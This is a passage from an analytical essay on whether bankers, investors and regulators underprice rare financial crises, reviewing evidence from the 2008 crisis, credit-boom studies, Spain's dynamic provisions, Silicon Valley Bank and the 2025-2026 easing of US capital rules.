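- **If the defaults depend on national house prices**, they tend to come together. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that house prices fall. Each security then has an 81 percent chance of default, compared with 1 percent if prices hold up. Its overall chance is still 5 percent (0.05 × 81 + 0.95 × 1), but the top slice now loses money whenever house prices fall, so its chance of a loss is also 5 percent.

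*The Economics of Structured Finance* (2009), by Joshua Coval, Jakub Jurek and Erik Stafford, explains that pooling loans and slicing the pool into securities removes much of the risk particular to one borrower or town, but leaves investors exposed to a general downturn. A small error in estimating how closely defaults are related can make a risky security look almost perfectly safe.

Analysts of CDOs wrongly treated defaults as largely unrelated because they relied on past market data, such as the price of insurance against default on lower-rated slices, which covered no national fall in house prices. Mortgage analysts avoided this error because they modelled individual loans and could work out how many borrowers would owe more than their homes were worth if prices fell everywhere.

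The two kinds of analyst often worked for the same bank. At UBS, mortgage analysts published reports showing that even a small fall in house prices would wipe out the lower-rated slices, while the bank was investing heavily in CDOs made from them. Foote and colleagues suggest that employees who saw the danger may have had no incentive to speak up, or that nobody listened. Similarly, the banker at the Bank of England's seminar told officials that nobody gained from showing management a severe stress test.

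### Which explanations survive

This evidence gives little support to the theory that bankers had forgotten earlier crises. Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz also found that the banks hit hardest in 1998 were hit hard again only nine years later, which forgetting does not easily explain. A defender of the theory could reply that 1998 taught bankers about Russian debt and hedge funds, not houses. But hardly any banker in 2006 had worked through a national fall in house prices, so they had no memory of one to forget.

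Honest learning from a short record is a better explanation, particularly for the CDO analysts. Cheng and colleagues accept that even someone who used all the available information rationally might have missed the bubble. But learning does not easily explain why mortgage managers bought homes more eagerly than stock analysts, who could see the same prices. Working in a booming business may have made the managers too optimistic, in which case incentives could have influenced what they sincerely believed.

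The low initial interest rates that made many mortgage borrowers speculative in Minsky's terms did not cause most of the defaults. Foote and colleagues found that 84 percent of borrowers who lost their homes from 2007 to 2010 had the same monthly payment when they first fell behind as when they took out the loan. Falling house prices mattered more, because borrowers in difficulty could no longer sell or refinance for enough to repay what they owed. This fits Minsky's broader point about debt that depends on rising asset prices, but it is little evidence of whether a long calm had caused such lending.

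Most bankers may have thought a crash was possible but unlikely, and had little incentive to find out how unlikely it was. A banker who thought this way could have bought a second home in 2005 and kept all their shares in the bank. The stronger claim, that most bankers knew a crash was coming, is very hard to defend.

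## Do markets underprice crises before they happen?

Market prices offer broader evidence than the personal investments of one group of bankers before one crisis. They can show how investors treated risk in many countries over more than a century. If investors are complacent, the reward for bearing risk should be small when a crisis is most likely.

### How to test for complacency

Muir (2019), in *Is Risk Mispriced in a Credit Boom?*, breaks the reward into two parts:

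risk premium = quantity of risk × price of risk

The quantity of risk depends on how likely and how large the losses are. The price of risk is the reward investors demand for each unit of it. In this equation, the premium is what investors keep on average after losses.

Suppose lenders charge 3 points a year for loans with a 4 percent chance of losing a quarter of their value. They lose an average of 1 point a year and keep 2. In a boom, the chance of the loss doubles and the average loss rises to 2 points. If lenders charge 2.5 points, they keep half a point for bearing twice the risk. They may be complacent, or they may mind risk less than before. If they charge only 1.5 points, they lose half a point a year on average. A greater appetite for risk can't explain that, because safe government bonds would pay them more. Negative average returns are therefore the clearest evidence of a mistake.

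A single crisis can't show whether markets underprice crises beforehand. In the data from *Credit Expansion and Neglected Crash Risk* (Baron and Xiong, 2017), the yearly return on bank shares has a standard deviation of about 29 percent, which implies roughly 50 percent over three years, so heavy losses after one boom could easily be bad luck. Studying only famous crashes also leaves out the booms that ended well. A fair test requires identifying every boom with a rule that investors could have applied at the time, then averaging the returns that followed.

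### Credit growth as a sign of danger

The test also needs a measure of danger that does not come from market prices, usually credit growth. Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor studied 14 rich countries from 1870 to 2008 in *Credit Booms Gone Bust* (2012) and found that crises tend to follow rapid growth in bank lending. The effect is modest. When a year's credit growth was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a crisis over the next five years rose by 2.8 percentage points. Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues got almost the same result from 42 countries between 1950 and 2016 in *Predictable Financial Crises* (2022).

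The warning is much stronger when asset prices are also rising fast. Greenwood and colleagues place a country in the "red zone" if, over the past three years, its debt grew faster relative to GDP than in 80 percent of their data and its asset prices rose faster than in two-thirds of it. They apply the rule separately to business debt with share prices and to household debt with house prices.

| Credit and asset prices over the past three years | Chance of a crisis starting within three years |
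|---|---|
| Neither growing unusually fast | About 7% |
| Household red zone | 37% |
| Business red zone | 45% |
| Both red zones at once | 79% |

The 79 percent figure is rough because it comes from only 19 country-years. The other results are more reliable. They hold when the data stop before the 2008 crisis and when the researchers set the thresholds using only past data. The chance of a crisis starting in the first year is only 13 or 14 percent, so investors usually had time to notice the danger and demand higher returns for it.

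### Bank shares after credit booms

Bank shareholders have a strong reason to watch for crises because they lose money when banks get into trouble, whereas governments often protect depositors. Baron and Xiong tested whether shareholders demand higher returns when the danger rises, using data on 20 rich countries from 1920 to 2012. They measured the three-year change in bank credit relative to GDP and compared it with each country's own past.

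The study defined a crash as a quarter in which bank shares lose more than 30 percent. On average, the chance of at least one crash within three years was 19.3 percent, and it rose by 5.4 percentage points when credit growth was one standard deviation higher. Yet the average return on bank shares over those three years was 11.4 percentage points lower. If investors had anticipated the higher risk, they would have paid less for the shares and earned more on average afterwards.

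| Bank credit growth compared with the country's past | Average return over the next three years, minus the return on cash | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 5 percent | +28.3% | 25 |
| Lowest 25 percent | +20.8% | 73 |
| Highest 25 percent | −12.5% | 99 |
| Highest 10 percent | −24.0% | 38 |
| Highest 5 percent | −37.3% | 19 |

After the largest booms, shareholders would have done far better to hold cash. The result is weaker without the Great Depression and the crisis of 2008, but the average return after the largest booms from 1950 to 2003 was still −17.4 percent, based on 13 observations.

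Booms often happen in several countries at once, so these observations are not independent. Baron and Xiong therefore grouped the largest booms into 19 historical episodes and counted each episode once. The average three-year return was then −18.0 percent, which is only just statistically significant. Bank shares beat cash in seven of the 19 episodes.

These returns are also logarithmic, which makes losses look larger and gains smaller. An investor who put the same amount into every episode would have earned the average of the ordinary returns, which, converted from the published figures, is a loss of about 9 percent. A loss of that size could easily be due to chance. Baron and Xiong report that their main results change little with ordinary returns, but the evidence for negative returns is fragile in the grouped episodes, which are the most demanding version of the test. There is much better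 evidence that returns are unusually low.

Neglect of rare crashes can't be the whole explanation either. The median three-year return, which a few crashes hardly affect, fell by 7.7 points, about two-thirds as much as the average. Most of the fall in the average therefore came from ordinary poor returns. Shareholders seem to have been too optimistic about banks in general, or unusually willing to take risks.

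Government guarantees do not explain such losses. A guarantee makes a bank's shares worth more, so investors should pay more for them, but not so much that they lose money on average. For part of the period, a better explanation is that investors drew reasonable conclusions from the data they had. Bank shares beat cash in the three years after the large credit booms in Japan in 1958 and 1962 and in Britain in 1960, so an investor in the mid-1960s who looked back over 20 years would have had little reason to fear a boom. But Baron and Xiong find that since at least the 1980s, investors could have seen the danger in past data.

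### A challenge from shares and houses

Muir repeated the analysis for shares in general and for housing, using 140 years of data from 17 countries. Faster credit growth again came before lower returns and more frequent crashes. But after large booms, the average return above cash was about −1 percent for shares and about 2 percent for housing. The figure for shares was too close to zero to be clearly negative. Both assets normally earn about 5 percent.

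Investors therefore accepted much less reward for more risk. Suppose a one-standard-deviation rise in credit growth cuts the premium on shares from 5 percentage points to 3 and raises the chance of a crash within three years from 27 to 34 percent, which is close to what Muir found. The reward per unit of crash risk then falls by about half.

A fall of this size need not be a mistake. People may mind risk less when times are good, and a standard theory predicts that they will after their spending has grown quickly. But when Muir controlled for economic growth over the previous five years, credit growth still predicted low returns about as well as before. That rules out one simple explanation for a greater appetite for risk, but others remain possible, and Muir concludes that there is no "smoking gun" for mispricing.

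### Credit spreads before crises

Credit spreads, the extra interest that investors demand on riskier bonds compared with safer ones, show more directly what lenders charge. Krishnamurthy and Muir (2017), in *How Credit Cycles across a Financial Crisis*, collected spreads from 19 countries over about 150 years. Many of the early ones come from the *Investor's Monthly Manual*, which listed the prices of government, railway and other bonds traded in London. Some countries' bonds were riskier than others', so the researchers divided each spread by that country's average.

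In the five years before a crisis, spreads were about 34 percent lower than in normal times, after allowing for growth in credit and GDP. For example, a spread that was usually 2 percentage points would have been about 1.3. Muir cites 23 percent from another version of the study, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Spreads were especially low before the most severe crises.

Credit was also growing fast in these years. Rapid lending at low spreads suggests that lenders were competing to lend, because higher demand from borrowers alone would have let lenders charge more. The low spreads also count against the model of Gomes and colleagues, in which the premium on risky loans rises as a crisis approaches.

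However, the comparison begins with known crises and examines the spreads before them. Spreads could have been just as low before many quiet periods, in which case lenders would have been right to relax. Krishnamurthy and Muir therefore also tested whether low spreads predict crises. A crisis was substantially more likely after several years of low spreads combined with high credit growth, but the result was much weaker when they used only information available at the time.

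The result also depends on what counts as a crisis. The signal predicted panics, in which creditors run from banks, but was surprisingly weak when the list of crises also included large falls in bank shares without a panic. Credit growth on its own predicted crises less strongly than in Schularick and Taylor's study. *How Credit Cycles across a Financial Crisis* (Krishnamurthy and Muir, 2025), the version published in the *Journal of Finance*, still reports that spreads tend to drop to low levels before crises while credit growth accelerates.

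### Calm markets before credit booms

*Learning from History* (2018), by Jon Danielsson, Marcela Valenzuela and Ilknur Zer, came closer to testing Minsky's claim about long calms than studies of credit booms do. It used up to 211 years of data from 60 countries and separated share-price volatility into a slow-moving trend and departures from that trend. Long periods of unusually low volatility predicted banking crises, although the level of volatility did not. Those periods also came before rapid credit growth and higher bank leverage.

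This is the order of events that Minsky described, and it also fits the volatility paradox. It helps less in choosing between theories of why calm leads to lending, because a bank that follows a value-at-risk rule, a lender who learns without bias from quiet years and a lender who forgets past shocks would all lend more after a calm period.

Muir finds that credit grew faster in the five years after share prices had been calm, but that high past returns on shares or houses made no clear difference. These results fit theories in which investors judge future risk by recent risk better than theories in which good news makes investors careless. Credit also grew more slowly when a country had been through a financial crisis in the past five years, as we would expect if fear fades with time.

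Calm in the stock market was followed by more credit, but steadier GDP did not clearly lead to more lending. This evidence therefore gives little support to the idea that the Great Moderation's steady output by itself caused the lending boom.

### Evidence that markets fear disasters

Other evidence suggests that investors take rare disasters very seriously. Over the long run, shares have returned several percentage points a year more than safe assets, a gap that is hard to explain by ordinary economic ups and downs. Robert Barro argued in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (2006) that investors demand this extra return because of the risk of wars, depressions and other disasters. According to Lu and Stachurski's *Rare States and Long-Run Pricing* (2026), Barro put the chance of a disaster at 1.5 to 2 percent a year, with falls in GDP per person of 15 to 64 percent.

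Such a rare event can matter so much because money is worth more to people who have become poor. In a simple version of the theory:

premium in quiet years ≈ chance of disaster × share lost × value of an extra dollar in the disaster

Suppose a disaster has a 1.7 percent chance each year and cuts both share values and people's spending by 40 percent. The average loss on shares is only about 0.7 percentage points a year. But for someone with a risk aversion of 4, an extra dollar is worth 0.6⁻⁴, or about 7.7, times as much in the disaster as in normal times. That person would demand a premium of about 5.2 points, which is close to the premium shares have paid.

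On this account, the high returns investors earn for decades are fair compensation for the risk of a disaster that has not happened yet. This is a serious objection to any claim that markets generally ignore rare shocks.

The weakness is that prices reflect the perceived chance of disaster multiplied by the dislike of loss, so prices alone can't separate the two. With a risk aversion of 2, the same person would demand only 1.9 percentage points of extra return. To demand 5.2 points, they would have to believe the chance of disaster was about 4.7 percent, almost three times the true chance. The high return on shares could therefore come from accurate beliefs and a strong dislike of loss, or from exaggerated fear like that of the investors in Shiller's surveys.

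Lu and Stachurski model how rare disasters affect the prices of payments due at different dates. A disaster that is very unlikely to start soon hardly changes the price of a payment due next month, but it can dominate the price of one due decades later. In their example, a component associated with disasters makes up about 95 percent of today's price for a fixed payment in 25 years. This figure follows from the model's assumptions, so it is not evidence that real investors price long-term bonds this way.

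Options give a more specific measure of the fear of crashes. A put option that pays only after a large fall in share prices is insurance against a crash. Before the crash of October 1987, such options on US shares cost roughly what a standard pricing model implied. Since then, they have usually cost much more. Mark Rubinstein, who described the change in *Implied Binomial Trees* (1994), called it "crash-o-phobia".

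Joshua Coval and Tyler Shumway found in *Expected Option Returns* (2001) that protection against sharp moves in share prices is expensive. Buyers of a combination of options that pays off after a large rise or fall lost about 3 percent a week on average. Buyers of any insurance should expect to lose money on average, and a few years without a crash will make crash insurance look overpriced. But losses this large are hard to reconcile with the idea that investors ignore the risk of sudden shocks.

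The lasting change after 1987 also counts against the simplest version of disaster myopia. The forgetful lender's premium in the earlier example fell to zero after 17 quiet years, but crash insurance was still expensive compared with ordinary options almost 20 years after the crash.

### Expensive on average, cheap in booms

Lenders can overcharge for risk on average and still undercharge when losses are most likely. Suppose a shock would destroy 25 percent of a loan's value, and the chance of one is 2 percent in four years out of five and 8 percent in the fifth, a boom year. The fair premium is 0.5 percentage points in normal years and 2 points in the boom, which averages 0.8 points. Lenders who charge 1 point every year are charging too much on average, but only half the fair premium in the boom.

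These lenders have failed to notice that the danger changes, even though they have not forgotten anything. If they also become less fearful in the boom and charge half a point, they collect a quarter of what they need.

Returns on bank shares roughly fit the idea that markets underprice crises before they happen. In Baron and Xiong's data, returns are very high after credit has grown unusually slowly and negative after it has grown unusually fast. Option prices in 2006 also fit. Options that insured against a crash were expensive compared with other options, but all options on US shares were cheap because investors expected small price movements.

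The high returns after slow credit growth may have causes other than excessive fear among investors. After a crisis, the people who normally own bank shares may have lost too much money to buy more. Baron and Xiong also suggest that shareholders may underestimate the chance that the government will rescue the banks. News of a rescue would then raise returns even if investors had not exaggerated the danger of a crisis.

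Muir found that credit spreads and dividend yields were about 30 percent higher in the five years after a crisis, even after allowing for weak economic growth. Investors thus seem to demand much higher returns for taking risk after a crisis than in a boom. Disaster myopia predicts this pattern, but most of these studies sort years by credit growth, not by time since the last shock. They therefore don't show whether the risk premium shrinks steadily over 10 or 20 quiet years, which is the hypothesis's most distinctive claim.

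### False alarms

Even a good warning sign is often wrong. Greenwood and colleagues count a warning for each year that a country spends in a red zone. A crisis began within three years of 34 of the 75 business warnings and 42 of the 114 household warnings. When they combined the two, a crisis followed 61 of 170 warnings within three years, so nearly two-thirds were false alarms.

These counts treat each year in the red zone as a separate warning, so one boom can be counted several times. The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006, and its crisis began in 2007. The warnings of 2002 and 2003 count as false because they came more than three years before the crisis, although the danger was already building. Denmark's warnings of 2005, 2006 and 2007 count as three successes, although they all preceded the same crisis in 2008.

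Greenwood and colleagues also tested a "yellow zone" with lower thresholds, which includes all the red-zone years. It catches more crises than the red zone but gives many more false alarms.

| | Red zone | Yellow zone |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 170 | 515 |
| Warnings with a crisis in the next three years | 61 | 103 |
| Crises with a warning in the previous three years | 32 of 50 | 41 of 50 |

Suppose a government responds to each warning by restraining credit for a year, at a cost of 0.5 percent of GDP. Following the red-zone rule would then cost a total of 85 percent of one year's GDP across all the countries and years, or about 2.7 percent for each of the 32 crises. If a crisis costs 10 percent of GDP, the rule is worthwhile as long as restraining credit prevents a little over a quarter of the damage.

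Extending the warnings to the yellow zone adds 345 warnings but catches only nine more crises. Acting on them would cost about 19 percent of GDP for each additional crisis caught, which would not be worth paying even if the government could prevent all of the damage. The costs are invented, but the example shows why a warning rule can be useful even if most of its warnings are false, and why catching every crisis would be too expensive. Greenwood and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a fuller model, in which never acting on a warning makes sense only if false alarms are extremely costly compared with missed crises.

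Acting on a correct warning can cost an investor almost as much as acting on a false one. Spain's credit growth crossed Baron and Xiong's threshold for a large boom at the start of 2004, well before the 2008 crisis. Someone who sold Spanish bank shares then would have been right about the danger, but those shares earned about 72 percent more than cash over the next three years. Even investors who recognise a boom may therefore have good reason not to bet against it.

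## Can regulators stay cautious through a long calm?

Investors who recognise a dangerous boom can lose money by acting too early, but a bank regulator has no yearly return to protect. Guttentag and Herring therefore thought supervisors were better placed than banks to resist disaster myopia, but that supervisors in 1986 were mostly failing to do so.

### Why supervisors share the optimism

Supervisors mainly checked a bank's current condition, and even their computerized "early warning" systems were designed to detect trouble that had already begun. A bank with high profits and few bad loans could pass every check even if a single shock would ruin it.

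To restrain a bank, a supervisor has to argue that a shock is likely enough to matter, and there is no objective way to show this. Suppose the supervisor puts the chance at 4 percent a year and the bank puts it at 1 percent. The probability of ten straight quiet years is 66 percent if the supervisor is right and 90 percent if the bank is right, so such a calm slightly favours the bank's estimate. Supervisors also doubted that they had the skill or the legal power to limit exposures, and in optimistic times they tended to share the banks' view of the odds.

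US supervisors went no further than a method that Guttentag and Herring call "measure and confront". The agencies defined a bank's exposure to a foreign country uniformly. They then made sure that each bank knew how its exposure compared with other banks', that it had a proper system for deciding on exposures, and that its directors heard about the largest ones. This helps if the directors have simply overlooked the danger. But it leaves the decision to the bank, and a comparison with other banks is reassuring when all of them are overexposed.

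The method also came late. Supervisors adopted it for foreign loans only after those loans had grown very large. Savings and loan associations, which funded long-term mortgages with short-term deposits, came close to insolvency when interest rates jumped between 1978 and 1981. Their federal supervisor did not begin to measure and confront interest-rate risk until 1984.

Regulators preferred to demand more capital, which absorbs losses of any kind. Banks found ways around this, and in 1985 many US banks sold their headquarters. If a building is recorded at $1 million and sells for $3 million, the bank's reported capital rises by $2 million, although it can bear no more losses than before. A bank can also use extra capital to support riskier loans. Regulators could prevent that by tying capital to particular dangers, but they tended to recognise a danger only after it had caused losses. They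 began requiring extra capital for loans to foreign countries after the debt crisis, and mostly for countries that were already struggling to pay.

Guttentag and Herring wanted supervisors to list plausible shocks in advance and limit banks' exposure to each. US law already limited loans to a single borrower, usually to 15 percent of capital. If the same limit had applied to whole countries, losing half of all loans to Brazil would have cost a bank at most 7.5 percent of its capital. At their actual average exposure in 1982, the nine big US banks would have lost 24.4 percent. Supervisors can set such a limit without estimating the odds of a shock, but it would also have restricted lending to Japan, which never defaulted.

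### Rules that loosen in booms

Regulators may not only share the optimism of a boom but also relax the rules. In *Regulatory Cycles*, Dagher (2018) examined ten famous booms and busts, from the South Sea Bubble of 1720 to the crises of 2008. After the South Sea Bubble, Britain's Parliament enforced a law that banned new joint-stock companies without its approval. It repealed the law in 1825 under heavy lobbying, at the height of the next bubble, which burst the same year and led to new reforms. Dagher found much the same pattern in most of the other cases. Governments loosened rules or supervision during the boom, and after the crash the government changed and rules became stricter. The Swedish crisis of the 1990s fitted this pattern least well.

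Because Dagher started from famous crashes, we cannot learn from the study how often governments loosened rules without a crash. Regulation is also hard to measure, so Dagher relied on historians' accounts of whether it was getting tighter or looser.

Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, gives the clearest statement of the memory explanation in *Booms and Busts and the Regulatory Cycle* (2025). He argues that people forget the causes of a crisis as it recedes and come to see the rules as a burden. One of his own examples fits this poorly. In the 1980s, Congress and regulators loosened the rules for savings and loan associations partly because the industry was already in trouble, in the hope that it could grow its way out. They were trying to avoid admitting to a disaster, which is different from forgetting one. By 1989 more than 500 of the remaining associations were insolvent, and the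 clean-up eventually cost $160 billion.

Barr also counts failing to update old rules as weakening regulation. That is reasonable as policy advice, but it makes the pattern harder to test, because almost every boom involves some new practice that the rules do not cover.

Other explanations need no forgetting at all:

- **Lobbying:** Banks gain a lot from looser rules, while the cost is spread thinly over everyone else. Dagher cites many studies that explain banking laws by private interests, and wonders whether Sweden was different because its institutions were less open to them.
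- **Elections:** Almasi, Dagher and Prato (2022), in *Regulatory Cycles*, show in a model that competent politicians may take risks with regulation to set themselves apart from incompetent ones.
- **Learning:** Aizenman, in *Financial Crisis and the Paradox of Under and Overregulation*, models voters who update their beliefs by Bayes's rule. Quiet years lower their estimate of the danger, and with it their support for costly rules.

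Learning from quiet years could lead voters to repeal rules that are worth keeping. Suppose a crisis costs 20 percent of a year's GDP, and a set of rules halves the chance of one at a cost of 0.3 percent of GDP a year. If the yearly chance is 4 percent, the rules save an average of 0.4 percent of GDP a year, which is more than they cost. Voters who learn like the careful lender in the earlier example start with the right estimate of that chance, but after nine quiet years their estimate has fallen to just below 3 percent. They now think the rules save slightly less than 0.3 percent, so they vote to repeal them.

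Barr thinks lobbyists succeed more often when the last crisis seems far away. This would explain the timing of deregulation better than lobbying alone, since banks want looser rules every year.

### Spain's automatic reserve

If regulators expect to become less careful, they can commit themselves in advance. Spain did this in 2000 with dynamic provisions, which made banks build up a reserve in good years for loans that had not yet gone bad. From 2005 the rule was roughly:

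yearly addition to the reserve = *a* × growth in loans + *b* × total loans − provisions for loans already in trouble

For medium-risk loans, *a* was 1.8 percent and *b* was 0.65 percent. The table applies these rates to a bank that begins with €1,000 million of loans, expands quickly and later has a bad year.

| € million | Boom year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Change in loans | +200 | −50 |
| Total loans at the end of the year | 1,200 | 1,150 |
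| Provisions for loans in trouble | 1 | 25 |
| Addition to the reserve | +10.4 | −18.4 |
| Total charge against profit | 11.4 | 6.6 |

The bank would have charged 1 in the boom and 25 in the bad year without the rule. The rule makes the bank look less profitable in the boom but reduces the damage in the bad year, as long as the reserve lasts.

Richard Herring, who developed the theory of disaster myopia with Jack Guttentag, later assessed the Spanish rule in *Countercyclical Provisions, a Partial Answer to Disaster Myopia*. He points out that supervisors have little influence over a bank while it is growing and making money. An automatic rule spares them an argument they would probably lose. It is based, in effect, on the assumption that banks are currently underestimating risk.

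The rule still depended on an estimate, and the Bank of Spain based the rates on only one business cycle, the most recent. By the end of 2007, banks' provisions of all kinds came to about 1.3 percent of their assets. Losses on loans to builders and property developers were far larger, and Spain eventually used about €41 billion of European loans to rescue its banks. Some critics suggested that the reserve had made people complacent. Herring finds this highly implausible and thinks the reserve reduced the damage but was too small.

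Research on individual loans supports that view. Gabriel Jiménez, Steven Ongena, José-Luis Peydró and Jesús Saurina (2017), in *Macroprudential Policy, Countercyclical Bank Capital Buffers, and Credit Supply*, compared banks that the rule affected to different degrees. During the crisis, an extra percentage point of reserves raised a bank's lending to a firm by about 9 percentage points and the firm's employment by about 6. The rule did much less to restrain the boom, because firms that could borrow less from one bank borrowed more from others.

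So the reserve helped absorb losses but did not slow lending. Spain could introduce the rule because its central bank also controlled banks' accounting, and according to Herring, the move to common international standards ended it. Fading memory of the crisis was not the reason. Accountants had never liked certifying losses that nobody could yet verify, and tax authorities generally dislike provisions that reduce taxable profit.

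### Buffers and stress tests

Basel III, the international agreement on bank capital that followed the 2008 crisis, includes a countercyclical buffer with a similar purpose. Regulators can require extra capital while credit is growing fast and release it in a slump. The agreement's guide depends on how far credit, as a percentage of GDP, is above its long-run trend:

buffer = 0.3125 × (gap − 2), with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets

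Risk-weighted assets count safer assets for less. With credit 6 percentage points above trend, the guide gives a buffer of 1.25 percent.

The guide is only advice, unlike the Spanish rule. Officials have to decide that a boom is dangerous while most people are enjoying it, and the Federal Reserve has never set the US buffer above zero. The Bank of England avoids part of the problem by treating 2 percent as the normal level, so it has a buffer to release even if it fails to spot the boom. It cut its buffer from 1 percent to zero in March 2020 and raised it to 2 percent in July 2023.

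Herring doubts that releasing a buffer works well in a panic. Investors who see a regulator let banks reduce their protection just as losses are rising may take it as a sign of desperation.

Stress tests estimate whether a bank could survive a severe recession today. Banks' own tests before 2008 were mild, partly because they relied on data from calm years. Since 2013, the Federal Reserve's policy has generally been to make unemployment rise by 3 to 5 percentage points in its severe scenario, or by more if needed to reach 10 percent. Unemployment has to rise further when it starts lower, so the test becomes harsher as the economy improves. In the 2026 test, unemployment rose by nearly 5.5 points to 10 percent, house prices fell by about 30 percent and commercial property prices fell by 39 percent, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026).

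This sets the size of the recession but not the kind of shock. The Federal Reserve's severe scenario in February 2022 assumed that short-term interest rates would stay near zero. A month later, the Fed began its fastest series of rate increases in four decades.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed because of rising interest rates. Its deposits more than tripled in the boom years of 2020 and 2021, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds that paid low interest. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5 percent loses about a fifth of its value once new bonds pay 4 percent. By the end of 2022, SVB had unrealized losses of about $15 billion on bonds it had classified as "held to maturity", almost as much as its capital. About 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured. On March 9, 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion, and by the next morning they had asked for another $100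 billion.

In *Bankers suffer from 'disaster myopia'; regulators shouldn't ignore it*, Kenneth Thomas, a former student of Guttentag, blames SVB's failure on forgetting and reports that Guttentag also saw it as disaster myopia. SVB's chief executive testified that he had expected low rates to last because the Federal Reserve itself had called inflation "transitory". Thomas adds that rates had been low for over 20 years. But the Federal Reserve's main rate had been above 5 percent as recently as 2007, so if the bankers thought high rates would not return, they had forgotten fairly quickly.

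Reviews by the Federal Reserve and the US Government Accountability Office both concluded that supervisors had found problems at SVB but had been too slow to escalate them. The Federal Reserve's review, which Barr led, found that SVB had repeatedly broken its internal limits on interest-rate risk since 2017. In 2022 the bank changed an assumption in its model, which made the risk look smaller without reducing it. When SVB failed, it had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. Yet examiners had continued to rate its handling of interest-rate risk as satisfactory. They issued a formal warning about its interest-rate modelling in November 2022, and were still preparing to lower the rating when the bank collapsed.

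Weak rules contributed to SVB's failure. A 2018 law and the rule changes that followed let banks of its size leave unrealized losses on bonds out of their regulatory capital. But even the stricter rules for the largest banks counted only losses on bonds classed as "available for sale", which were about $2.5 billion at SVB, and not losses on bonds held to maturity. SVB had also become a large bank too recently to have taken the Federal Reserve's stress test, and a test that assumed low interest rates would not have exposed its main weakness.

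Slow enforcement best explains the supervisors' failure. In effect, they measured the danger and raised it with the bank, which responded by adjusting its model. Guttentag and Herring had described a very similar weakness in 1986. Barr's review attributed the delay partly to a shift towards lighter supervision after 2018, although he already favoured stricter rules, which may have influenced that conclusion. Disaster myopia explains the conduct of the bank's managers more convincingly than that of the supervisors, and perhaps also explains why the central bank did not test for higher rates.

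### The easing of 2025 and 2026

After SVB failed, US regulators first planned to tighten the rules. Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, proposed raising capital requirements for the biggest banks by 19 percent, and later by 9 percent instead, Banking Dive reports. Neither plan took effect. After Michelle Bowman took over the post in 2025, policy shifted toward looser rules.

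- **November 2025:** Regulators relaxed the leverage requirement for the eight largest banking groups. Kress (2026), in *Courting Crisis*, calculates that it fell from 5 percent of total exposures to an average of 3.9 percent in April 2026.
- **February 2026:** The Federal Reserve froze the extra capital that banks need because of their stress-test results until 2027.
- **March 2026:** Regulators proposed a US version of the last part of Basel III, new rules for other banks, and a lower surcharge for the largest. Together with the planned changes to stress tests, these would cut the largest banks' requirements by 4.8 percent, those of large regional banks by 5.2 percent and those of smaller banks by 7.8 percent, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026).
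- **September 2026:** The Federal Reserve decided to average stress-test results over two years and to ask for public comments on its models and scenarios every year, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*.

The March proposals were not yet final on December 1, when Bowman told Congress that she expected the Federal Reserve to vote on the Basel rules that month, according to Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026), a Reuters report.

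A 5 percent leverage requirement allows a bank's exposures, including those off its balance sheet, to reach 20 times its capital, while a 3.9 percent requirement allows almost 26 times. The overall effect on capital is disputed. American Banker reports in *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* that a Federal Reserve official put the reduction from the March package at $20 billion to $21 billion. For the largest banks, Barr's figure was $60 billion and Kress's was $88 billion. The figures differ partly because they cover different sets of changes. Barr's, for instance, includes the leverage rule.

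Europe has moved less. The EU applied most of the final Basel III rules in January 2025 but postponed those on trading risk to 2027, and the UK scheduled its version for January 2027. In December 2025, the Bank of England lowered its benchmark for banks' overall capital from 14 to 13 percent of risk-weighted assets, while warning that risks to financial stability had grown during the year.

### Fading memory or overdue repair

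Barr sees the US changes as part of the cycle he described the previous summer. In *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2026), he counts more than 20 significant places where the March plan is weaker than the international agreement, and notes that the Federal Reserve had cut its supervisory staff by over 30 percent. Jeremy Kress adds that each step may be defensible on its own, but together they leave the system clearly weaker. The largest US banks bought back a record $33 billion of their own shares in the first quarter of 2026.

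In *Capital Rules for the Real Economy*, Bowman (2026) makes the best case for the changes. When the Federal Reserve introduced the surcharge for the largest banks in 2015, it promised to review the formula regularly to allow for inflation and economic growth, but it never completed a review. If the economy grows 5 percent a year, including inflation, a bank that grows at the same rate will be 63 percent larger after ten years. Under a fixed formula, its surcharge can rise even though its importance to the economy has not changed. Bowman also argues that strict rules push lending to firms outside the banking system, and that requirements will remain above those of 2019.

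Correcting the surcharge for growth is reasonable, and would be equally so right after a crisis. The claim about lending is weaker. Kress points out that banks' share of credit grew between 2011 and 2016 while capital requirements rose, though banks were also recovering from the crisis then.

The size of the change does not suggest that regulators have forgotten 2008. Kress expects the banking system's main capital ratio to fall from 13.4 to about 12.9 percent. At the largest banks, the same ratio had risen from low single digits to roughly 13 percent after the crisis. Forgetting does not fit the timing well either, because plans went from a 19 percent increase to a cut in less than three years, which is too fast for memory to fade. Bowman and another governor, Christopher Waller, had already voted against the 19 percent plan in July 2023, four months after SVB failed. The difference was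 who was in charge after the 2024 election. The long calm may still have weakened resistance. Powell (2026), in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals by Chair Jerome H. Powell*, supported asking for comments on the proposals and observed that it had been "almost two decades since the crisis".

The details of the March plan fit disaster myopia better than its overall size does, because two of them would ease capital requirements for things that failed in 2007 and 2008. The first is short-term borrowing. In 1986, Guttentag and Herring complained that no capital rule took account of banks' dependence on it. The surcharge later did, and short-term borrowing came to account for about 30 percent of the surcharge instead of the intended 20. Bowman's plan would restore the 20 percent. Barr replies that the higher share showed that the problem was bigger than regulators had thought, and that such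 borrowing grew from about 30 to 40 percent of the banks' risk-weighted assets between 2016 and 2024. The second is securities made from pooled loans. The plan would give all of them the favourable treatment that Basel III reserves for simple and transparent ones.

The same plan would make more large banks count losses on available-for-sale bonds, which Jerome Powell describes as a lesson of 2023. The plan is therefore stricter about the most recent shock and looser about the older one, as we would expect if regulators judge dangers by how easily they come to mind.

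## Is lending to the AI boom complacent?

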